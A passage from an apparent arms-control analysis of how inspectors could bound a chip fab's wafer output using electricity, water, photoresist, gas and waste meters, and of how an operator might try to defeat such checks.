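| 2023 | 23,220 | 40.5 | 573 |
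| 2024 | 25,550 | 37.1 | 689 |
| 2025 | 28,770 | 34.7 | 829 |

TSMC's water figures imply almost the same numbers of layers, so the fall in 2023 is unlikely to be a misprint. The chip industry was in a slump that year, and UMC, another Taiwanese manufacturer, was using only 66% of its capacity in the last quarter. TSMC printed about 25% fewer layers than in 2022, but its electricity use rose by 10%.

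New equipment probably explains much of this. TSMC's *Sustainability Accounting Standards Board Index* reports "total production" of about 15 million wafers in 2022 and 16 million in 2023. Since the number of layers fell by a quarter, these figures are more likely to be capacity than wafers made. If so, electricity use rose slightly faster than capacity while output fell. New fabs use power while engineers install and test the tools, before the fabs produce many wafers. The totals cover many sites, so they don't prove that one fab's load would stay the same if its production fell by a quarter, but they suggest that a large share of the load is fixed.

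An inspector who used the 2022 figure of 27.7 kWh to estimate output in 2023 would have calculated 838 million layers, 46% more than TSMC printed. As an upper bound, that would have been correct but almost useless. Using the 2023 figure in 2025 would have been worse, because the supposed maximum of 710 million layers is below the 829 million that TSMC printed.

Year-to-year changes alone don't help much, because the additional electricity per additional layer varies widely. It was about 48 kWh from 2021 to 2022, negative from 2022 to 2023, 20 kWh from 2023 to 2024, and 23 kWh from 2024 to 2025.

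Electricity use per layer can also change quickly within a single manufacturing process. TSMC says its 3-nanometre process produced 50% more layers per kWh in its second year of volume production than in its first, so the electricity used per layer fell by a third. Rising volume may account for much of the improvement, but an inspector who kept using the first year's figure would have set the upper limit on output a third too low. Chen's *Energy Efficiency Standards Initiative* describes a longer trend in the other direction, with energy per unit of wafer area rising 5 to 10% a year across the industry.

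Ordinary efficiency projects can also cut electricity use by as much as hidden production would raise it. TSMC says the 2,141 energy-saving measures it took in 2025 save about 900 GWh a year, or 3% of its electricity. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study in which recovering heat from exhaust air reduced total energy use by 11.4%. At the model fab, either saving could offset the hidden run's extra electricity if half the load were fixed. Inspectors would have to know about such projects and measure their effects separately.

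### Tools that go to sleep

The fixed load is large partly because fabs have habitually left everything running. According to SEMI, they used to have no good way of knowing when a tool and its support equipment could safely reduce their power. SEMI's E167 standard lets the fab's software signal a tool to enter an energy-saving mode. E175 lets the tool relay the signal to support equipment such as vacuum pumps and abatement units, which clean the waste gases. The tool and its support equipment must then return to full performance before the next wafer.

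Good measurements comparing a machine's idle and processing power are hard to find for scanners, etchers and pumps, although it is clear which parts' power use ought to change. An etching tool's plasma goes off between wafers, but its pumps ordinarily keep running to hold the vacuum. An idle EUV scanner still has to keep its light source ready and its mirrors at a stable temperature. TSMC says that an energy-saving programme for its EUV scanners cut their peak power by 44% without reducing capacity, and that field tests saved up to 8% of a tool's annual energy, but it does not give separate figures for idle and processing power.

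The company says its electric abatement units have backups that it used to keep at 700 to 1,000°C in case the main unit failed. Letting the backups go into a sleep mode now saves 85 GWh a year across 2,444 units, or an average of about 4 kilowatts (kW) each. The backups had used that electricity regardless of how many wafers the company processed.

A hypothetical etching tool shows how much sleep modes could change the relation between electricity use and output. It has six chambers with two 1 kW plasma generators each, which is at the low end of what SEMI describes. The pumps, cooling and other equipment constantly draw 40 kW, so the tool uses 52 kW when processing and 40 kW when idle. A sleep mode would reduce the idle power to 15 kW. The tool processes for 600 of the 730 hours in a month, and the hidden run adds 24 hours of processing.

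| | Power when not processing | Electricity for declared work | Extra for the hidden run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sleep mode | 40 kW | 36,400 kWh | 288 kWh (0.8%) |
| Sleep mode in every idle hour | 15 kW | 33,150 kWh | 888 kWh (2.7%) |

The hidden wafers now show up about three times as strongly in the electricity total, because each extra hour of processing replaces an hour of sleep. But the total also depends on how the idle time is arranged, since a tool needs time to wake up and putting it to sleep between wafers may not be worthwhile when the gaps are short. If only half the idle hours fell in long enough gaps, the declared work would use another 1,625 kWh, almost twice what the hidden run adds.

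The fab also chooses when to adopt the sleep mode. If it did so in the month the hidden run began, the tool's electricity use would fall by 6.5% despite the extra wafers. Inspectors therefore need a meter on the tool to find out which mode it is in before they can interpret its consumption.

### Metering the tools one by one

In its two pilot fabs, SEMATECH found that about 20% of the tools used 80% of the tools' electricity. The survey's average fab had 212 tools, so about 42 meters would have measured most of the tools' electricity use. Since tools used about 41% of the fab's electricity, those meters would have recorded roughly a third of the total. The model fab is much larger and would need many more meters.

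Measurements of individual tools can be consistent with the total for all tools. Engineers at one of the SEMATECH fabs measured 89 tools for between 3 and 48 hours each, multiplied the results by the number of similar tools, and added them up. The sum was close to, but slightly below, the readings from cables that supplied only tools. However, the engineers relied on the fab's own count of tools and its managers' figures for how much the tools were used.

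The survey also shows how far manufacturers' power ratings exceeded measured consumption in six areas of the fab.

| Type of tool | Share of tool electricity | Median ratio of rated to measured power |
|---|---|---|
| Thin-film deposition | 24.7% | 3.8 |
| Plasma etching | 21.7% | 4.6 |
| Furnaces and other heating | 17.2% | 5.0 |
| Lithography | 15.1% | 2.7 |
| Ion implantation | 9.5% | 2.7 |
| Wafer cleaning | 8.0% | 4.8 |

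A typical etching tool rated at 100 kW would have drawn about 22 kW. Manufacturers base the rating on the highest load that could occur, such as every heater switching on at once, which rarely happens in normal use. The ratio of actual to rated power varied widely between tools. Some lithography and cleaning tools apparently drew several times their rating, while one etching tool drew less than 0.5% of its rating. Some of these extremes are probably mistakes.

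The survey is less clear about how easily fabs could install such meters. The pilot studies found that engineers could measure working tools without disrupting production. Yet SEMATECH also says that measuring tools can be very expensive and carries a relatively high risk of accidents and of interrupting the tool. It selected only 131 tools for individual measurement to limit the cost and risk. Both statements could be true if the work is safe only when skilled electricians do it without rushing. Inspectors could have permanent meters installed while tools were down for maintenance, but they would still have to pay for each meter.

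A tool meter can also detect the bursts of plasma power. In the invented etching tool, each burst raises the power by 30%, from 40 to 52 kW. An inspector could count these bursts without knowing the fab's fixed load or its electricity use per wafer. The bursts can't be seen in the site's total, because thousands of tools switch on and off at different times. SEMATECH notes that individual tools' loads can vary a great deal while their combined load stays fairly uniform.

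To count wafers, an inspector would need meter readings every few seconds. The survey's meters took several samples but generally stored only one reading every 15 minutes. That was adequate for an energy survey, but it would average together three or four etches of four minutes each.

An energy manager would meter the tools that use the most electricity, but those tools may not give the best wafer count. Furnaces use a lot of electricity, but the amount may indicate little about how full they are. Polishing machines used only 1.9% of the tools' electricity in the survey, yet their motors give a clearer signal for each wafer.

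Metering the cables that supply groups of tools is cheaper. One fab in the survey measured all 638 of its tools at 14 circuit breakers. Some fabs had separate supplies for areas such as etching or ion implantation, which would let inspectors exclude the air conditioning and much of the effect of the weather. Inspectors would still have to separate fixed from variable load within each group, because the combined readings would not show individual wafers.

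## Water and process chemicals

A fab rinses its wafers after most cleaning, etching and polishing steps, so its tools need more water when it makes more wafers. Some meters show this increase more clearly than others, depending on which water they measure. The fab takes city water from the public supply and purifies part of it into ultrapure water for the tools. Cooling water carries heat away from the tools and chillers and never touches a wafer.

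Cooling water adds the least to what inspectors can learn from the electricity meter. Most of it circulates in closed pipes, and the main loss is evaporation from the cooling towers, which depends on how much heat the plant gives off. Nearly all the electricity a fab uses ends up as heat, and evaporating a litre of water takes about 2.4 megajoules. If all the heat from the model fab's 190 MW left through the towers, almost 7,000 m³ of water would evaporate a day. A water meter on the towers would largely measure electricity use again, with extra error from the weather, though it could help expose a falsified power meter.

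### City water per mask layer

TSMC drew an average of 153.3 litres of tap water for each mask layer on each 300 mm wafer in 2025, down from 161.0 in 2024. At the 2025 rate, the model fab would take in about 613,000 m³ a month, or 20,000 m³ a day.

That average includes new fabs that were still qualifying their processes. TSMC attributes about 20% of its tap water to them and calculates that the average without them would have been 122.3 litres per layer. Dividing the remaining water by 122.3 litres gives about 830 million layers, the same as for the whole company. Either the new fabs used some 25 million m³ of water and printed almost no layers, or TSMC subtracted their water but not their layers. If 122.3 litres is right for an established fab, an inspector who used the company-wide 153.3 would underestimate its output by a fifth.

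The figure also leaves out other sources of water, because TSMC's *2024 Sustainability Report* defines unit water consumption as tap water only. In 2025 the company's Taiwanese fabs took in another 22.7 million m³ of reclaimed water (wastewater treated for reuse), which adds about 27 litres per layer to the company's average. Some sites also collect rainwater or condensation from air conditioning, and the company's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, relies on groundwater. Inspectors would have to meter all of these supplies. If the model fab moved 5% of its intake from the city mains to a reclaimed supply, the city meter reading would fall by more than the hidden run could add.

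### How recycling hides the extra wafers

Fabs recover most of the water that drains from their tools. TSMC's average recycling rate for process water appears to have been 86.2% in 2025. The amount of fresh water a site needs is then roughly

I = U × (1 − r) + C

where *I* is the intake, *U* the ultrapure water going to the tools and *r* the share of it that the fab recovers and reuses. *C* covers everything else, including cooling towers, taps and toilets, and the scrubbers that wash waste gases with water. The next table applies this to the model fab. The flows are invented, but they are consistent with TSMC's recycling rate and its tap water per layer.

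| m³ a day | Declared wafers only | With the hidden run | With the hidden run and slightly more recycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrapure water to the tools | 50,000 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Recovered from the tools' drains | 43,000 (86%) | 44,720 (86%) | 45,000 (86.5%) |
| Cooling towers, scrubbers and other uses | 13,000 | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| City water entering the site | 20,000 | 20,280 | 20,000 |

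The hidden run adds 4% to the tools' water use but only 1.4% to the fab's city water use, because the fab recycles most of the extra water. If the fab also raises its recycling rate by about half a percentage point, the city meter shows no increase. Such a change would not look suspicious, since TSMC's recycling rate ranged from 85.4% to 90.3% between 2021 and 2025. TSMC's new water-saving measures in 2025 saved 6.7 million m³, equal to about 5% of its tap water.

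The table also assumes that the tools' water use rises in proportion to output. If half of that use were fixed, the hidden run would raise the site's intake by only 0.7%.

Inspectors could avoid the effect of recycling by metering the ultrapure water that leaves the purification plant and subtracting what flows back. The water normally circulates in a loop, and any that the tools don't take returns to the plant. But if 70,000 m³ went out each day and 20,000 came back, a 1% error in the outgoing meter would be 700 m³, about a third of what the hidden run uses.

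### Meters on the lines to single tools

A meter on the ultrapure water line to one cleaning or polishing tool measures the water before any of it reaches the recycling system. The weather, the cooling towers and the source of the city water don't affect the reading. Inspectors could clamp ultrasonic meters to the outside of the pipe, which would avoid opening a line that has to stay extremely clean.

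Such a meter can also record how the flow changes over time. Suppose a tool that cleans one wafer at a time spends 60% of the month rinsing. It draws 10 litres a minute while rinsing and 2 litres a minute between wafers, to keep the water in its pipes fresh. The hidden run would add 4% to its rinsing time but only 2.8% to its total water use, because each extra minute of rinsing replaces a minute of idle flow. A count of the rinses would show the full 4% increase, and it would stay the same if engineers reduced the rinse flow to save water.

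Some cleaning tools dip a whole batch of wafers into a tank. As with batch furnaces, the fab could probably add wafers to a partly full batch without changing the meter reading. Meters on individual tools work best where the tool handles one wafer at a time and inspectors know how many times each wafer goes through it.

### The 2025 water audits at Hsinchu

Outside auditors already go into fabs to examine their water use. The Alliance for Water Stewardship's *Certification Report* (2025) describes an audit of two TSMC fabs in Hsinchu, Fab 5 and Fab 12A, under the alliance's standard for responsible water management. Three auditors from the inspection company TÜV Rheinland were on site from 18 to 21 March 2025. They visited the water purification system, the wastewater plant and its discharge point, the chemical warehouse, the hazardous waste store and one of the reservoirs that supply the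 city water. They also interviewed seven people, including science park officials, a supplier and a local resident.

The flow figures came from TSMC's own monitoring system, which records city water, process flows, discharge and rainwater every 15 seconds. The certification report mentions no flow measurements by the auditors. The auditors checked that the site had identified and quantified its inflows, losses, storage and outflows. Their suggested improvements included putting water for firefighting, storage tanks and other inflows on a single map, and analysing how much rainwater and reclaimed water vary from year to year.

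The auditors found no breaches of the standard and recommended the highest level of certification. That result is reasonable for an audit of water management, but it doesn't verify the volumes. The report even gives the planned capacity of a reclaimed-water plant as 10,000 m³ a day in some places and 1,000 m³ a day in others.

For arms control, the audit is useful evidence that a leading chipmaker will let outsiders see its water systems for several days, and that detailed flow data exist. Inspectors would still have to check the sensors or install their own. They would also have to assess explanations like those TSMC gave for changes in water use at these sites, which included research trials and moving production between plants. Recycling rates also differed. Fab 5 recovered 74.6% of its process water and Fab 12 recovered 87.5%, so Fab 5 had to replace about twice as large a share.

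### Photoresist

Fabs buy many of their chemicals in containers, which inspectors can count and weigh. Photoresist use probably tracks wafer passes more closely than the use of any other process chemical, because a wafer needs a fresh coat for almost every exposure, including rework.

Feng, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *Method and Apparatus for Coating Photo Resist over a Substrate*, a TSMC patent, that a 300 mm wafer has generally taken 0.6 to 1.5 ml of resist per coat. Their method reduces this to 0.4 to 0.6 ml by changing the rotation speed several times during coating and bringing a narrower nozzle closer to the wafer.

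*NOWPak® Bottles*, a data sheet from the supplier Entegris, lists bottles for lithography chemicals in sizes from 1 to 20 litres. At 0.5 ml per coating, a 1-litre bottle would hold enough for 2,000 coatings and a 20-litre bottle enough for 40,000.

| Bottle | Coatings | Finished wafers, at 80 coatings each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 2,000 | 25 |
| 4 litres | 8,000 | 100 |
| 10 litres | 20,000 | 250 |
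| 20 litres | 40,000 | 500 |

The model fab's declared wafers would need 2,000 litres of resist a month, or 500 four-litre bottles. The hidden run would need another 80 litres, or 20 bottles. Entegris sells one version of its four-litre bottle in boxes of 24, so a month's hidden resist would fit in a single box. The fab might also have stockpiled this resist before the inspectors arrived.

An estimate of output from resist purchases depends heavily on the volume per coating. If the fab used 2,000 litres in a month, inspectors would calculate these outputs:

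| Assumed resist per coating | Coatings | Wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ml | 6.7 million | 83,300 |
| 0.4 ml | 5.0 million | 62,500 |
| 0.48 ml | 4.2 million | 52,100 |
| 0.5 ml | 4.0 million | 50,000 |
| 0.7 ml | 2.9 million | 35,700 |

Reducing each coating by 0.02 ml would save enough resist for the hidden run. The pumps may be off by about half that much. SUSS's *High Precision Dispense System*, an equipment maker's product description, claims that the dispensed volume is accurate to within 2%. If every coating were 2% below its set volume, 2,000 litres would be enough for 51,000 wafers instead of 50,000.

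To set an upper bound on output, inspectors need the smallest volume of resist that can coat a wafer evenly. Feng and colleagues measured this on bare wafers. A thin resist worked with 0.4 ml but not with 0.3 ml, and a slightly thicker one worked with 0.5 ml but not with 0.4 ml. If inspectors used 0.3 ml as the minimum, they would calculate that the model fab could have made up to 83,300 wafers, a bound far too high to be useful.

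The 0.3 ml limit comes from the coating method tested, and engineers could find a better one. A finished coat 40 nanometres thick contains only about 0.003 ml of material, less than 1% of what the nozzle dispenses. Much of the rest is solvent, which evaporates, but a lot of resist also flies off the edge of the wafer. The volume dispensed has already fallen a lot. Peterson, in slides for an American research centre on cleaner chipmaking, gives about 5 ml for a 200 mm wafer, though for a much thicker coat. Li, Lehmann and Greene (2005) found in *Evaluation of photo resist coating performance of small dispense nozzle size* that 0.4 to 0.5 ml was enough for the thinner resists they tried and 0.9 to 1.0 ml for the thicker ones.

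Chipmakers have a strong financial reason to keep reducing resist use. Feng and colleagues put the savings from their method at more than $10 million a year, and say that EUV resist costs much more than DUV resist. An inspector therefore couldn't treat a fall in resist use as a sign of cheating.

Some resist never reaches a wafer. When a fab changes a filter, it flushes the line with resist until the bubbles are gone. If each flush took 8 litres, ten flushes would use 80 litres, as much as the hidden run.

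Counting the coatings avoids most of these problems, because each wafer needs its own dose, however large or small. Shiraishi's *Novel Bubble Sensing Systems for Advanced Lithography* describes a flowmeter that Entegris has built into its dispensing system to detect bubbles in the resist. A similar meter under the inspectors' control could record every dose. This count, like any other made at the coating machine, would mainly help to check the scanner counters. Resist purchases could serve as a rough check on both.

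### Slurry, precursors, gases and acids

Polishing slurry is a liquid full of fine abrasive particles, which the polishing machine pumps onto its pad. Each polish uses an amount equal to the flow rate multiplied by the time, so total consumption follows the number of polishes fairly well until engineers change the flow rate or the time. Machines can also use slurry to prepare a new pad. Fabs use a much larger volume of slurry than of resist. If each polish took 0.2 litres and each wafer needed 15 polishes, the hidden run would require 6,000 litres of slurry a month, compared with 80 litres of resist, so the slurry would be harder to bring in without a record.

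Deposition precursors are the gases and liquids that react to form a film on the wafer. Each film must contain a certain number of atoms, which gives inspectors a physical minimum for precursor use per wafer. This minimum is probably too far below actual use to help, because much of the precursor leaves the chamber unused or coats the walls. Consumption per wafer also depends on film thickness and, in furnaces that coat a whole batch, on how full the furnace is.

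Etching gases flow while a wafer is in the chamber, so the amount used tracks the number of wafer passes, much as plasma use does. The amount of gas used to clean deposition chambers tracks wafer passes less closely, because the fab chooses how often to clean. If it cleans after every five wafers instead of every four, it uses 20% less cleaning gas per wafer.

Many of these gases contain fluorine and are powerful greenhouse gases, so American regulators already require fabs to account for them. eCFR's *Monitoring and QA/QC requirements*, in the official online code of US federal regulations, allows a fab to divide its gas consumption among its processes using a model based on wafer passes or wafer starts. The fab must then test the model on the gas it uses most among those it has to divide up this way, comparing modeled with actual consumption over at least 30 days. The two may differ by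 up to 20%.

The 20% limit is a regulatory tolerance, and a good model may do much better. But a model that was off by 20% would be far too inaccurate to reveal the hidden run. According to the eCFR, fabs that use such a model must also report the result of the comparison and the measure of production they used. Regulators should therefore have evidence from many fabs of how well wafer counts predict gas use. Those results would be more informative to inspectors than the 20% limit, though they come from the fabs' own records.

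Inspectors would also need to weigh the gas containers when the containers leave the fab. Some gas stays behind in each one, and US rules let a fab calculate the remainder from the pressure or weight at which it normally changes containers. If a fab that normally leaves 10% of the gas behind starts leaving only 6.4%, it gets 4% more gas from the same number of containers.

Hydrogen use could help reveal an EUV scanner that the fab had not declared. These scanners need hydrogen to keep their light source clean and stable, and TSMC puts the consumption at more than 400 litres a minute for each machine. A scanner running all month at that rate would use about 17,500 m³, or roughly 1.5 tonnes. TSMC does not say how much the flow falls between wafers, so hydrogen may be a poor way to count wafers.

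Cleaning acids probably have the weakest link to wafer passes. A fab can use one bath of acid for many batches and decide when to replace it. It can also recycle the acid, as TSMC does with sulfuric acid. Some acids also have other uses in the plant. TSMC cut its use of hydrochloric acid and other chemicals in parts of its ultrapure water system by more than 20% by taking advantage of cleaner reclaimed water. An inspector who looked only at hydrochloric acid deliveries might mistake this cut for a fall in production.

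Published figures cover only some of these quantities. TSMC reports company averages per mask layer for tap water, wastewater and the waste it sends to contractors, and its patent gives the amount of resist used per coating on a 300 mm wafer. The Hsinchu audit cites an industry benchmark of 12.13 litres of water per square centimetre, or almost 8,600 litres per 300 mm wafer, but this benchmark doesn't adjust for the number of layers. At TSMC's average water use per layer, each of the model fab's 80-layer wafers would need about 12,300 litres.

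For advanced processes, comparable figures are harder to find for slurry, precursors, etching gases, acids and the ultrapure water that a single tool uses. Inspectors would probably have to get these figures from calibration runs in the fab itself.

### Waste and exhaust

Most of what goes into a fab comes out as waste, so inspectors can compare the fab's waste with its declared purchases. If the fab brought in chemicals without recording them, its waste would be too large for those purchases. Waste contractors can also supply figures from outside the fab, because they have their own reasons to weigh what they collect.

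TSMC reports that its fabs in Taiwan sent at most 1.08 kg of waste per mask layer to contractors in 2025. If waste rose in proportion to output, the hidden run would add about 170 tonnes a month. But a fab can treat more of its waste on site. TSMC recovered 33% of its waste in Taiwan in-house in 2025 and aims for at least 35% in 2026. Reaching that target would reduce the waste leaving the site by about 3%, which would offset most of the waste added by the hidden run.

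TSMC's yearly totals suggest how well waste and water follow production. The layer figures are inferred from its electricity use, and the emissions figures for perfluorinated compounds, a group of fluorine gases, come from the TSMC index of accounting data.

| Change from the year before | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer layers | −25% | +20% | +20% |
| Tap water | −3% | +8% | +16% |
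| Wastewater | +7% | +13% | +14% |
| All waste, including what TSMC recovered | −7% | +16% | +21% |
| Emissions of perfluorinated compounds | −25% | +3% | no figure |

Waste followed production more closely than water did when output was growing, but it fell by only 7% in the slump of 2023. Emissions fell by the same percentage as output that year, but in 2024 output rose by 20% and emissions by only 3%.

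This is probably because emissions depend as much on exhaust treatment and the choice of gases as on the number of wafers. TSMC says its newer treatment units reduce greenhouse gas emissions by 95%. If a fab increased the share of a gas that its units destroy from 95% to 95.2%, its emissions of that gas would fall by 4%, enough to cancel the effect of the hidden run. TSMC also expected to cut its use of one group of fluorine gases by about 16% in 2024 by switching to gases that do less harm to the climate.

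To use exhaust as a check, inspectors would have to test the treatment units themselves. The eCFR sets a precedent by requiring fabs that rely on their own measurements to test a random sample of their units for each gas and type of process. The sample is at least 20% over the first two years and 15% in each three-year period after that. A fab may substitute another random unit if testing the first would disrupt production, but it can't put off the same unit more than three times in a row. An arms inspector might want a stricter rule, since a fab could use this exception to delay tests on a line making hidden wafers.

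Inspectors can trace fluorine even after treatment units break up the gases containing it, because the units cannot destroy fluorine atoms. Much of the fluorine ends up in the water that washes the exhaust, and then in sludge that the fab sends away or processes. In 2024 the authorities at Hsinchu sampled wastewater from the fabs and found too much fluoride. Part of the fix was to adjust the sprinklers in the air ducts, so some of the fluoride may have come from the exhaust. After allowing for gas that escapes, the fluorine in the water and sludge should roughly match the fluorine in the chemicals the fab bought. If there is more than the declared purchases can explain, that would suggest the fab bought chemicals it did not declare. Estimating how many wafers the excess represents would be much harder, because fabs also clean wafers with hydrofluoric acid, and inspectors cannot distinguish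 its fluorine atoms from those in etching gas.

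## How a fab could mislead the meters

Most of the errors described so far are unintentional, but a fab hiding 2,000 wafers a month would try to push every reading in its own favour. To do so, it must make at least one of the four assumptions behind an upper bound false: that every wafer uses what is being metered, that all consumption passes through a meter, that inspectors know the minimum each wafer consumes, and that the readings are true.

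The first premise is the hardest for an operator to get around. A fab can swap EUV exposures for DUV ones, but counters on both kinds of scanner would record the change. It could in principle press some patterns into the wafer with a stamp instead of printing them with light, but that requires a different kind of machine, which inspectors should notice. An operator would more likely try to undermine the other three premises, or let the meters record the hidden wafers and then misreport what they are.

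### Supplies and tools that bypass the meters

If half the model fab's electricity use is fixed, the hidden run needs 2.8 GWh a month, or 3.8 MW on average. One buried 11,000-volt cable could carry that. The run also needs about 280 m³ of extra city water a day, which a pipe 7 cm wide or ten tanker truckloads could deliver.

For data centres, Baker and colleagues recommend searching for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and comparing the measured power with the cooling equipment, the electrical installations and the heat the site gives off. At a fab, this comparison should expose a large hidden supply. But 3.8 MW is only 2% of the model fab's 190 MW, and measuring the heat leaving such a plant that precisely would be very hard.

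A site with its own generator can easily change its grid meter's reading, even when the meter is accurate, as a paper mill in Maine did. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), a settlement with the US energy regulator, the mill used about 20 MW and generated part of it on site. In 2007 it joined a scheme that paid customers for drawing less from the grid than a baseline, set from five working days of meter readings. On each of those days the mill turned its generator down by 3 MW shortly before measurement began at 7 a.m., and back up just after it ended at 6 p.m. The extra grid power cost about $10,000. Over the next six months or so, the mill collected $379,016 for reductions that never happened. It accepted these facts without admitting fraud.

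A fab could run its generators harder in the months when it makes hidden wafers. Diesel generators would burn around 700,000 litres a month, and inspectors could see the deliveries, roughly one tanker truck every working day. A gas pipeline would be less conspicuous, so inspectors would have to meter the gas too. The best defence is a sealed meter on every generator, but this works only if inspectors have found all the generators.

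Power from hidden cables and generators bypasses only the meters at the edge of the site. A sensor on a tool's own power cable or water line gives the same reading wherever the supply comes from.

Inspectors can calculate chemical use by adding deliveries to the opening stock and subtracting the closing stock. That won't help if the fab keeps a second stock elsewhere. A year of resist for the hidden run is 960 litres, or 48 of the largest bottles, which would fit in a small cold store. Resist usually keeps for months rather than years, so the fab would have to replenish the store. Here too, a sensor at the point of use works better.

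An undeclared tool is a more serious threat, because exposures made on it aren't counted. At an assumed 250 wafers an hour, one DUV scanner could make all 120,000 of the hidden run's DUV exposures by running 480 hours a month. The scanner could also be in another building. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-a-Mole* describes an overhead track that carries wafers between two fabs owned by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. In practice they form one fab, but US export rules treat them as two. One is on a US blacklist, while the other may import equipment because it officially runs only older processes. SemiAnalysis clearly suspects that the two share work, though the track alone doesn't prove it. Inspectors would have to cover every building that such a track reaches.

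An unmetered scanner would also let a fab manipulate the count by photomask. That method takes the lowest of the 80 counts as its limit, so the fab could keep the limit at 50,000 by printing just one layer of the 2,000 hidden wafers on the secret scanner, which would take eight hours a month. But the count for each of the other 79 masks would be 52,000 different wafers, and inspectors would find 2,000 wafers that had apparently missed a layer and carried on through the fab. To make the counts agree, the operator would have to print all 80 layers of the hidden wafers on undeclared scanners, including 40,000 exposures on an EUV machine. Inspectors should therefore compare the counts with one another as well as taking the lowest.

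### Wasting electricity and water during calibration

The operator can undermine the third premise by making each wafer appear to need more resources than it does. Suppose inspectors spend a month counting 50,000 wafers themselves and measuring what the fab consumes. The operator knows the dates, so it leaves idle tools running, flushes the pipes and dispenses too much resist. Later it stops the waste and uses the savings to make hidden wafers.

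| | Needed for 50,000 wafers | Wasted during calibration | Needed later for 52,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity a month, half of it fixed | 138.8 GWh | 2.8 GWh | 141.6 GWh |
| Ultrapure water to the tools a day | 50,000 m³ | 2,000 m³ | 52,000 m³ |
| Photoresist a month | 2,000 litres | 80 litres | 2,080 litres |

In every row the last figure equals the first two combined, so the meter readings for a later month with 52,000 wafers are the same as those for the calibration month with 50,000. Inspectors would estimate 50,000 wafers whether they treated the wasted electricity as fixed load or as consumption per wafer. At $100 a megawatt-hour, the wasted electricity would cost about $280,000, or $65,000 if the calibration lasted a week. The fab would get about 75,000 AI dies a month in return.

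FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) describes how Linde, an industrial gas company, did much the same thing at its air separation plant in Indiana, which can draw 330 MW and is larger than the model fab. Linde also took part in a scheme that paid for reducing electricity use below a baseline, which was an average of certain days in the previous 45. Linde worked out that seven days of high consumption would set the baseline for the next 38. From 2020 it ran some equipment solely to use more electricity, and vented the gases it had distilled. It received about $48.5 million from the scheme between 2017 and 2022. Linde agreed to repay the money and pay a $10.5 million penalty, accepting the facts but neither admitting nor denying a violation. A fab with its own nitrogen plant, which also separates air, could waste electricity in the same way.

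Suggestive evidence also comes from Russian chemical plants that could earn carbon credits by destroying waste greenhouse gases. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports a study by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss that found two plants generated far more of these gases after crediting began in 2008.

The paper mill and Linde both knew which days would count. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring either so often that adjusting the plant each time becomes impractical, or at random times but often enough to keep the error small. Inspectors at a fab could also use the lowest consumption they ever observe as their reference figure.

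A patient operator could defeat these precautions by wasting electricity all year, at a cost of about $3.3 million, until the hidden run begins. Surprise visits would then never find lower electricity use. Inspectors might still notice idle tools drawing power, but they would need sensors on those tools and a good idea of how much power they normally draw when idle.

### Calling hidden wafers rework, tests or development

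Even if the meter readings are accurate and complete, the operator can offer innocent explanations for the extra consumption. A sudden rise in rework equal to 4% of output would attract attention. If the operator instead splits the excess equally among rework, tests, development and breakage, each category grows by only 1% of output, which sounds much more ordinary.

Inspectors can recognise real rework at the scanner, and for the other categories they can ask to see the wafers. The operator might respond by engraving the right identification numbers on worthless wafers. AI chip smugglers have reportedly tried something similar. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites The Information in describing how smugglers who heard an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers they had already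 sent to China and attached them to other servers.

Examining a wafer is safer than checking only its number, because a convincing fake of an 80-layer test wafer also needs 80 layers. Printing them takes as many exposures as the operator was trying to explain away, so the operator gains only if it has saved scrap from before the inspections. To guard against that, inspectors could photograph randomly chosen wafers during processing and use the small flaws unique to each one to check that the same wafers are brought for destruction.

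Development wafers are the hardest to check because they may carry a company's next product, and the company has good reason not to let foreign inspectors cut them open. An agreement could cap the number of development wafers that go unexamined. But a cap of 4% of output would be enough to hide the entire secret run, and a fab introducing a new process might legitimately need more.

### Altered counters and false data

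Nuclear inspectors have long left instruments unattended in plants that belong to someone else. According to *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008), the IAEA assumes its adversary is the plant's operator, supported by the host state. Before the IAEA approves an instrument, its own experts or an outside party must look for ways to defeat the design.

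Tolk and Zendel assume this adversary knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, can probably get a copy to practise on, and can make an exact counterfeit of a damaged enclosure. Asked whether anyone has ever tampered with the agency's data, they say that without proper safeguards "the only valid answer is 'I don't know'".

The defence is to seal the sensor, its cables and a secret key in a tamper-indicating enclosure, where electronics use the key to sign each reading. The signature proves which sensor produced the reading and when, and that nobody has changed it since. A sensor substituted by the fab can't produce valid signatures. Tolk and colleagues say that in at least one installation, signed data travels over the host country's own network and is stored on its computers.

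For a scanner counter, this would stop the fab from editing the total or replaying last month's data, but not from changing what the sensor measures. A current clamp, for example, records only the current that passes through its ring. If the fab ran a thin parallel wire around the outside to carry 4% of the current, the readings would be 4% too low but their signatures would still be valid. Inspectors would need to enclose a stretch of the cable along with the clamp, and ideally compare the clamp's readings with those from a different kind of sensor. Tolk and Zendel likewise warn that an operator could place shielding around a sample to influence a radiation measurement, and that an adversary might be able to tell from an instrument's electromagnetic emissions when it is taking a reading.

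Such protection is expensive to add later. Tolk and colleagues describe a nuclear plant whose builders had not put the long sensor cables in protective conduit. Workers had to retrofit several hundred metres of it, with sealed junction boxes, which cost much more than installing it during construction would have. Inspectors must also check the protected surfaces at random, sometimes from scaffolding.

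Fab machines need constant maintenance, which would complicate the use of seals on sensors. Each of the model fab's 25 DUV scanners could need up to four new laser chambers a year, or about two replacements a week across the fab. If a seal blocked this work, an inspector would have to attend each replacement, so it makes sense to put sensors where technicians seldom need to reach.

Enclosures can also monitor themselves and raise an alarm. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) covers both these active designs and passive ones, which someone has to examine. Tolk and colleagues think good active protection might make routine examinations unnecessary.

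An article in Disarmament Diplomacy, an arms control journal, complains that the IAEA adopted American seals made for domestic use with very minor changes. US laboratory staff dispute this and say they modified the seals before the IAEA adopted them. Domestic seals mainly have to stop a thief or a disloyal employee, whereas a treaty seal has to withstand a government that can spend months practising on copies.

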